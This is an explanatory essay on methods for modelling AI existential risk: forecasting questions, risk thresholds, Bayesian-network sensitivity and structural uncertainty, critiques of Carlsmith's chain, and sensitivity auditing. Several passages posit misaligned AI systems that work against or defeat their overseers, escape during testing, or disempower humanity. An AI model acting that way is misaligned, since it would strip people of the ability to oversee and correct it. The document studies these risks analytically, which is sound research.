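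The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. In most interviews they developed a series of increasingly strong warning signs at three dates, such as 2030, 2050 and 2070. They turned the suggestions from the interviews into 75 questions with precise criteria, and eight skilled forecasters estimated how each answer would change their own probability of extinction. The researchers then compared 13 of the questions with the ten most popular suitable AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

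| Source | Question | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual, by 2050 | 6.34% |
| Interviews | AI systems deprive many people of assets, votes or freedom of movement, by 2030 | 3.55% |
| Platforms | Success in aligning superhuman AI | 0.28% |
| Platforms | A computer passes a demanding version of the Turing test | 0.27% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions were more informative than all ten from the platforms. Among questions with a 2030 deadline, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions. The comparison was a little unfair to the platforms because they generally choose questions that people find interesting in themselves, whereas the interviewees could win $1,000 for a high-value question.

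The ratings came from only eight people, who were relatively sceptical and made some of their forecasts in a minute or less. An answer that would change their forecasts might not change a concerned expert's, and the interviewed experts put more weight on alignment. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series on a forecasting platform, lets anyone forecast the answers to four of the most informative questions and how each answer would affect the risk of extinction. Forecasts from a larger group could show whether the ranking holds.

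A yes to the top-rated question would also come too late for a policymaker to prevent much of the harm, because AI would already have caused large-scale deaths. Information can improve a decision only if it arrives while the decision is still open, and an entropy score doesn't account for timing. A less informative question that is answered earlier could therefore be more useful for the decision.

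### Who sets the threshold and the loss?

Somebody must choose the threshold before any of these calculations can begin. If deployment brings a benefit B and harm causes a loss L, deployment is worthwhile when P(H) is below B / L. Two parties who accept every probability in the network can still disagree about B or L, and therefore about whether to deploy.

Suppose the company receives the whole benefit of 0.05L but would pay only a fifth of the loss, while the public bears the rest. The company's threshold is then 0.05L / 0.2L = 0.25, while a regulator who counted the full loss would have a threshold of 0.05. With an average P(H) of 0.096, the company would deploy but the regulator would withhold. Making the company liable for the full loss would resolve this conflict, whereas more accurate probabilities would do so only if they moved P(H) below 0.05 or above 0.25.

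The company and the regulator would also value research differently. Under the uniform ranges, learning any single parameter could raise the company's estimate of P(H) to at most 0.164, which is below the 0.25 needed to change its decision. A single-parameter study is therefore worth nothing to the company, but learning P(M) is worth 0.0018L to a decision-maker who counts the full loss. If developers choose which parameters to study, they may reasonably neglect the ones that matter most to others.

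People can also disagree about moral questions. *Why They Disagree* sorts the premises in AI risk debates on the Lex Fridman podcast into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. A single probability can hide which of these premises people disagree about. A network can represent factual premises in its tables and causal ones in its arrows. A moral premise, such as how much weight to give people not yet born, affects L, and evidence about misalignment would not settle it.

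Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with thresholds set beforehand. They leave the level of tolerable risk to policymakers because it is a subjective choice that calls for democratic deliberation. Setting the thresholds beforehand makes it harder to choose them so that a favoured system passes.

Other industries already have numerical limits on risk. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has treated a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as intolerable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between those limits, it expects operators to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. If the sceptics' 0.12 per cent is spread evenly over the years to 2100, it comes to about one in 64,000 a year, in the middle band. The concerned group's 20 per cent comes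 to about one in 350, far above the upper limit. By this standard, operators would have to reduce the risk under either estimate, but only the concerned group's estimate would rule the activity out. The comparison is rough, and probably too lenient, because the limits apply to one person's risk and don't account for everyone dying at once.

A regulator who sets a limit also has to specify which output it applies to, or the developer can choose an output that meets it. In the example network, P(H) is 0.045 at the base values, averages 0.060 with PERT distributions and 0.096 with uniform ones, and has an upper bound of 0.426. With a limit of 0.05, the system would pass on the first figure and fail on the other three.

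## Can sensitivity analysis detect a wrong model?

The methods described so far vary the numbers in a network and keep its nodes and arrows fixed. Doubt about the nodes and arrows is called structural uncertainty. If the modeller has left out a cause of harm, the network has no parameter for that cause, so the cause has no bar in a tornado diagram and no Sobol index.

Suppose the example network leaves out theft. Criminals might steal the AI system and use it to cause harm, with a probability of 0.05, whether or not it is misaligned and whether or not oversight works. Then

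P(H) = 1 − (1 − 0.045) × (1 − 0.05) = 0.093.

The omission therefore halves the estimate. In the original tornado diagram, only the bar for P(M) extends past 0.093, and the next highest ends at 0.081.

The original diagram does not show that the model omits theft. Adding theft multiplies the slope of every existing parameter by 0.95, so the five bars keep their order and almost all their length. But if experts put the probability of theft between 0.01 and 0.2, the bar for theft would run from 0.055 to 0.236, about twice the length of any other.

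Interval methods also fail to detect a wrong model. Under the original bounds on P(H), 0.002 to 0.426, the system could meet a regulator's limit of 0.05. Including theft raises the lower bound to 0.052, so the system exceeds the limit whatever values the other parameters take within their ranges.

A missing arrow can also distort the result. Suppose a misaligned system would try to defeat its overseers, so that oversight fails with probability 0.6 when the system is misaligned and 0.225 when it is not. Oversight still fails 30 per cent of the time overall, but P(H) rises to 0.072. A wide range for P(O) can partly make up for the missing arrow if it includes 0.6, which also gives 0.072 in the original network. But better data on a parameter can make a structural error like this harder to notice. If testers staged a thousand incidents across a mix of systems and counted 300 failures, they would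 narrow the range for P(O) to about 0.27 to 0.33, which excludes 0.6.

### Adding time to Carlsmith's chain

Bates, who simulated Carlsmith's six steps with survey answers, argued in a second essay that researchers had worked hard on the probabilities in such models but had hardly examined the structure. The essay was an entry in a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which asked how likely an existential catastrophe from loss of control would be if people developed AGI by 2070.

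The chain multiplies the probabilities of the steps and ignores how long each one takes. Bates turned it into a race between three outcomes:

- an AI system outside human control causes a catastrophe
- researchers solve alignment so completely that this risk drops to zero
- another disaster, such as a pandemic or a permanent totalitarian government, happens first.

The simulation drew the timings at random from a 2022 survey of people interested in AI risk and counted whichever outcome occurred first. Bates kept the probability of each step at the survey average, so that only the change in structure could affect the result. The estimated risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8 to 6.7 per cent.

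Using average dates in a model can overstate the risk, as a simpler example shows. Suppose a catastrophe would come in either 2040 or 2060, and a solution to alignment in either 2050 or 2070, with even odds for each. If a model uses the average dates, 2050 for the catastrophe and 2060 for the solution, the solution always comes too late. But in one of the four equally likely combinations, the solution comes in 2050 and the catastrophe would have come in 2060. Allowing for that case lowers a 10 per cent risk to 7.5 per cent. Similarly, in the survey, the median date for a catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057 and the median date for alignment was 2060, but about a fifth of the respondents expected alignment first.

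The essay shows that a model's structure can affect its answer, but it is weak evidence that Carlsmith's chain overstates the risk. Bates added ways to forestall an AI catastrophe and no new ways to cause one, so the estimate could only fall. Some of the probability moved to other disasters, so the total risk fell by less than the AI risk did. If respondents had already allowed for progress on alignment when they estimated the steps, Bates counted that progress twice. Bates acknowledged that alignment might take several steps, or depend more on money or expertise than on time.

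The change is also small compared with the effect of the disputed probabilities. Carlsmith's high-end values raised his result from about 5 to about 40 per cent without any change in structure.

### Do long chains understate the risk?

Other critics think Carlsmith's structure makes the risk look too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares gave the premises of the shorter, three-premise version of the argument probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 per cent. These multiply to 77 per cent, compared with Carlsmith's 5 per cent. He thought even 77 per cent was probably too low, and worried that the report's numbers came mostly from what he called the multi-stage fallacy.

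Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the same charge against a blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog, who had estimated a 2.6 per cent chance of extinction from misaligned AI. The blogger multiplied the probabilities that people build superintelligent agents (0.9), that ordinary training fails to align them (0.3), that better methods also fail (0.3), that no near miss leads to a shutdown (0.4) and that the AI can defeat humanity (0.8). Harms quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute, whose account of the fallacy lists three mistakes: updating too little after each stage, overlooking other routes to the outcome, and giving every stage a middling probability.

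The first mistake can make a large difference. Suppose a catastrophe requires five steps, and each step has a probability of 0.9 if society is incompetent at managing AI and 0.1 if it is competent. If the two cases are equally likely, each step taken alone has a probability of 0.5, and multiplying the five probabilities gives 3 per cent. But once the first step has happened, society is probably incompetent, so the second step has a probability of 0.82. Given the steps before them, the third has a probability of 0.89 and the last two about 0.90. The correct product is 30 per cent.

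A Bayesian network gives the right answer if the expert supplies these rising probabilities, or if the modeller adds a node for competence with an arrow to every step. If the network instead has 0.5 at every step, a one-at-a-time analysis will not reveal the mistake, because changing any one step to 0.9 raises the product to only 5.6 per cent.

The blogger replied that each probability in the estimate was already conditional on the earlier stages, and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply. In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith accepted that shared causes matter and recommended making them explicit premises, such as very fast AI progress or general incompetence. But he doubted that the difficulty of alignment had much to do with when AI arrives or how well society responds. If he is right, the probabilities of later steps should rise less than they do in the example.

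Soares mentioned a missing route to catastrophe, in which people might deploy a misaligned system by accident. Harms adds deliberate misuse, a single rogue system among many aligned ones, and a gradual loss of human power. The blogger had estimated misuse separately, at 8 per cent. Carlsmith answered that almost any story of catastrophe from power-seeking AI satisfies his premises, and that the exceptions did not seem to account for anywhere near half of the risk. Even if they accounted for half, his 5 per cent would rise only to 10 per cent, so missing routes cannot explain most of the gap between him and Soares.

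Middling probabilities lower the estimate for whichever outcome is at the end of the chain. Harms gives an example in which that outcome is survival, so the estimated risk rises. Someone who says that humanity must survive superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, and gives survival a 99 per cent chance each year, ends up with a 63 per cent chance of catastrophe.

Soares's remedy is to write a chain for survival as well and reconcile the two. Suppose somebody assigns 80 per cent to each of five steps towards catastrophe and to each of five conditions for survival. Each chain multiplies out to about 33 per cent. The two outcomes should add up to 100 per cent, so about a third of the probability is missing. Either some of the probabilities assigned to the steps are too low, or one of the outcomes can be reached in ways that neither chain includes.

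Carlsmith found this approach helpful but objected that humanity might survive even if one of Soares's conditions failed. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* recommends treating the choice of chain as uncertain and comparing models of both kinds. Requiring a fixed list of conditions for survival may overstate the risk, because humanity has often got through earlier threats without a plan. But that precedent may be a poor guide if many separate developers could each cause a catastrophe.

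Defenders of chains argue that they expose assumptions that an overall intuition hides. The exchange between Carlsmith and Soares supports them, because it shows where the two disagree, which their overall estimates alone would not. Carlsmith's three probabilities were 65, 35 and 20 per cent, so he and Soares are closest on whether such AI will be built and furthest apart on whether misaligned systems would then disempower humanity. The disagreement about disempowerment accounts for about 55 per cent of the gap between their results on a logarithmic scale.

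### Comparing and averaging rival graphs

The simplest way to test structure is to build several plausible graphs and run them all. Here are four versions of the example network, with the original parameters at their base values except where a new arrow changes them:

| Structure | P(H) | Below a limit of 0.05? |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.045 | yes |
| Arrow from E to O (a warning leads the company to cut the probability of oversight failure to 0.1) | 0.034 | yes |
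| Arrow from M to O (a misaligned system works against its overseers) | 0.072 | no |
| Theft as a second route | 0.093 | no |

For this regulator, finding out whether a misaligned system would resist oversight could matter more than measuring the overall failure rate more precisely.

Model averaging combines the rival graphs by giving each a weight:

P(H) = w₁ × P(H in graph 1) + w₂ × P(H in graph 2) + …

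Weighting the four graphs equally gives 0.061. The interactive model in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* similarly lets users weight Carlsmith's chain against broader arguments, such as comparisons with earlier technological revolutions. For example, if the chain gives 5 per cent and the broader arguments give 20 per cent, weighting the chain three times as heavily gives a combined estimate of 8.75 per cent.

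Evidence can change the weights given to the graphs. Suppose investigators follow 100 systems known not to be misaligned, and six of them cause harm. That result is about 360 times as probable in the network that includes theft as in the original network. But if P(H without M) is 0.03, the top of its range, instead of 0.01, the ratio drops to about 3. An analyst could therefore mistake a missing cause for a wrong parameter and raise P(H without M) instead of adding the cause. There are no such counts for unprecedented catastrophes, so the weights remain a matter of opinion. Averaging also covers only the graphs that somebody has thought of.

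### Leak terms for unlisted causes

The leak in noisy-OR covers the unlisted causes of a single node, but a modeller can add one to any model's final outcome. If unlisted causes produce harm with probability ℓ, independently of the listed ones, then

P(H) = 0.045 + 0.955ℓ.

The leak now has a range and a bar like any other parameter. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes outside his six premises, which is effectively a leak.

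Setting the leak's value is difficult because nobody can describe the causes it covers. One approach is to estimate it from how often past risk assessments missed the route an incident took. If a fifth of past AI incidents happened by routes that the developers' assessments had not listed, the listed routes should account for four fifths of P(H). P(H) would then be 0.045 / 0.8 = 0.056, and the leak about 0.012. This assumes that catastrophes happen by unlisted routes about as often as ordinary incidents do. A leak can only raise the estimate, so it cannot represent a safeguard that the modeller has missed.

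### Extracting a graph from the same text twice

Two people can read the same argument and draw different graphs. In the master's thesis *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, Meyer (2025) measured how much such graphs differ. The thesis describes AMTAIR, a program that uses language models to turn written arguments into Bayesian networks. AMTAIR builds on *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), which manually mapped the main hypotheses and disagreements in debates about catastrophic AI risk. The thesis's background chapter, *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, estimates that each manual model took 200 to 400 hours of expert work.

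AMTAIR first uses a language model to list the variables in a text and the causal links between them. A person can then correct the resulting graph. Next, the program generates a question for every row of every probability table, and the language model answers from the text, turning words such as "likely" into numbers where necessary.

For comparison, two people independently extracted networks from a 2022 paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen on how current and near-term AI might contribute to existential risk. *Appendix N* explains that the paper suited the test partly because it sets out several causal pathways explicitly. According to the chapter *AMTAIR*, the two people spent four to six hours each, while the program took less than two minutes. *Appendix M* gives approximate figures for how far the two people agreed:

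| What they extracted | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Main causal links | 85% overlap |
| Nodes, matched by meaning | 70% overlap |
| Probabilities | correlation of 0.6 |

Some of the probabilities differed by as much as 30 percentage points. For instance, the paper says that AI "may intensify cyber warfare", which a reasonable reader could take to mean a probability anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7.

These results suggest that readers agree more about structure than about numbers, but they come from only two people. Even when readers agree on 85 per cent of the structure, the remaining differences can be important. The example network has three arrows, and adding one from M to O raised P(H) by 60 per cent. A more basic limitation is that the test measures whether people read a text in the same way, so if the paper omitted a cause of catastrophe, two readers who understood it perfectly would omit it too.

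The evidence for the program itself is weaker. *Appendix M* reports structural scores of 0.75 to 0.80, on a scale where 1 means the program found every correct item and added no wrong ones, but the main chapter says comprehensive validation "remains future work". The thesis also contains transcription errors. It lists six probabilities for Carlsmith's argument that multiply to 6.4 per cent, but gives the product as 5 per cent. Cai, Pan and colleagues warn in *Bayesian Network Structure Learning through Large Language Models* that language models often invent relationships and produce graphs with loops. Software can reject loops automatically, but someone who knows the subject has to check the graph for arrows that are plausible but false.

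In *Discussion*, Meyer considers the objection that different teams would build different networks from the same argument. He answers that the conclusion is robust if the networks support similar policies, and that the source is probably ambiguous if they do not. He also suggests testing each policy in several models. In one of his examples, mandatory safety certification lowers the probability that a company deploys a misaligned system from 0.7 to between 0.1 and 0.2, which cuts the risk of catastrophe from 5 to about 1.2 per cent. If such a system could also escape during testing, and this added three percentage points of risk that certification does not affect, the policy would cut the risk from 8 to about 4.2 per cent. That is a reduction of roughly half instead of three quarters.

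### Who chose the ranges?

In 2013, Saltelli and colleagues proposed a broader check called sensitivity auditing. An auditor examines how the model's output responds to its inputs, and also how people built and used the model. The auditor asks who paid for the model, which assumptions its builders left unstated, whether outsiders can rerun it, and whether it answers the question policymakers need answered.

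The auditor also checks the ranges. Suppose the developer of the AI system in the example network wants to draw attention away from misalignment. The developer keeps the base value of 0.2 for P(M) but narrows its range:

| Result for P(M) | Experts' range, 0.05 to 0.6 | Developer's range, 0.18 to 0.22 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Length of bar | 0.096 | 0.007 |
| Place in the tornado diagram | first | last |
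| First-order Sobol index, uniform distributions | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Value of learning it, where L is the loss from harm | 0.0018L | 0 |

Every calculation in the developer's column is correct. Somebody who saw only those results would conclude that research on misalignment was not worth funding.

Only the slope, 0.175, is the same in both columns, so an auditor can use it to calculate how wide the range for P(M) must be for P(M) to rank first. The next-longest bar, for P(O), is 0.054 long, so P(M) ranks first if its range is wider than 0.054 / 0.175 = 0.31. The auditor can then ask what evidence justifies a narrower range. The developer's range is only 0.04 wide, although informed groups disagree by 0.55.

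Pedigree scoring rates the quality of the evidence behind each number. It is part of a system that Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz published in 1990 for describing uncertain quantities in policy research. A common version gives each number from 0 to 4 points on four criteria:

- proxy: how closely the thing measured matches the thing the model needs
- empirical basis: whether the number comes from plentiful direct data or from speculation
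- method: how well established the procedure is
- validation: whether anyone has checked the number against independent evidence.

Dividing the total by 16 gives a strength between 0 and 1. These are invented scores for three parameters in the example network, next to their first-order Sobol indices with uniform distributions over the experts' ranges:

| Parameter | Proxy | Empirical basis | Method | Validation | Strength | Sobol index |
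|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(M) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| P(H given M and O) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| P(O) | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

The parameters that deserve the most suspicion are those with a high index and a low strength, here P(M) and P(H given M and O). A strength of 0.19 is also hard to reconcile with the developer's claim to know P(M) to within 0.02. Small differences in strength mean little, though, because the scores are themselves judgments and adding them up gives a point for validation the same weight as a point for method.

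Later researchers extended pedigree scoring from numbers to assumptions. Reviewers judge how plausible an assumption is, how many alternatives the modeller had, and whether colleagues would have made the same choice. Omitting an arrow from M to O would score badly, since many researchers expect a misaligned system to resist oversight. But reviewers can score only the assumptions they notice, so at least some reviewers should be people who did not build the model.
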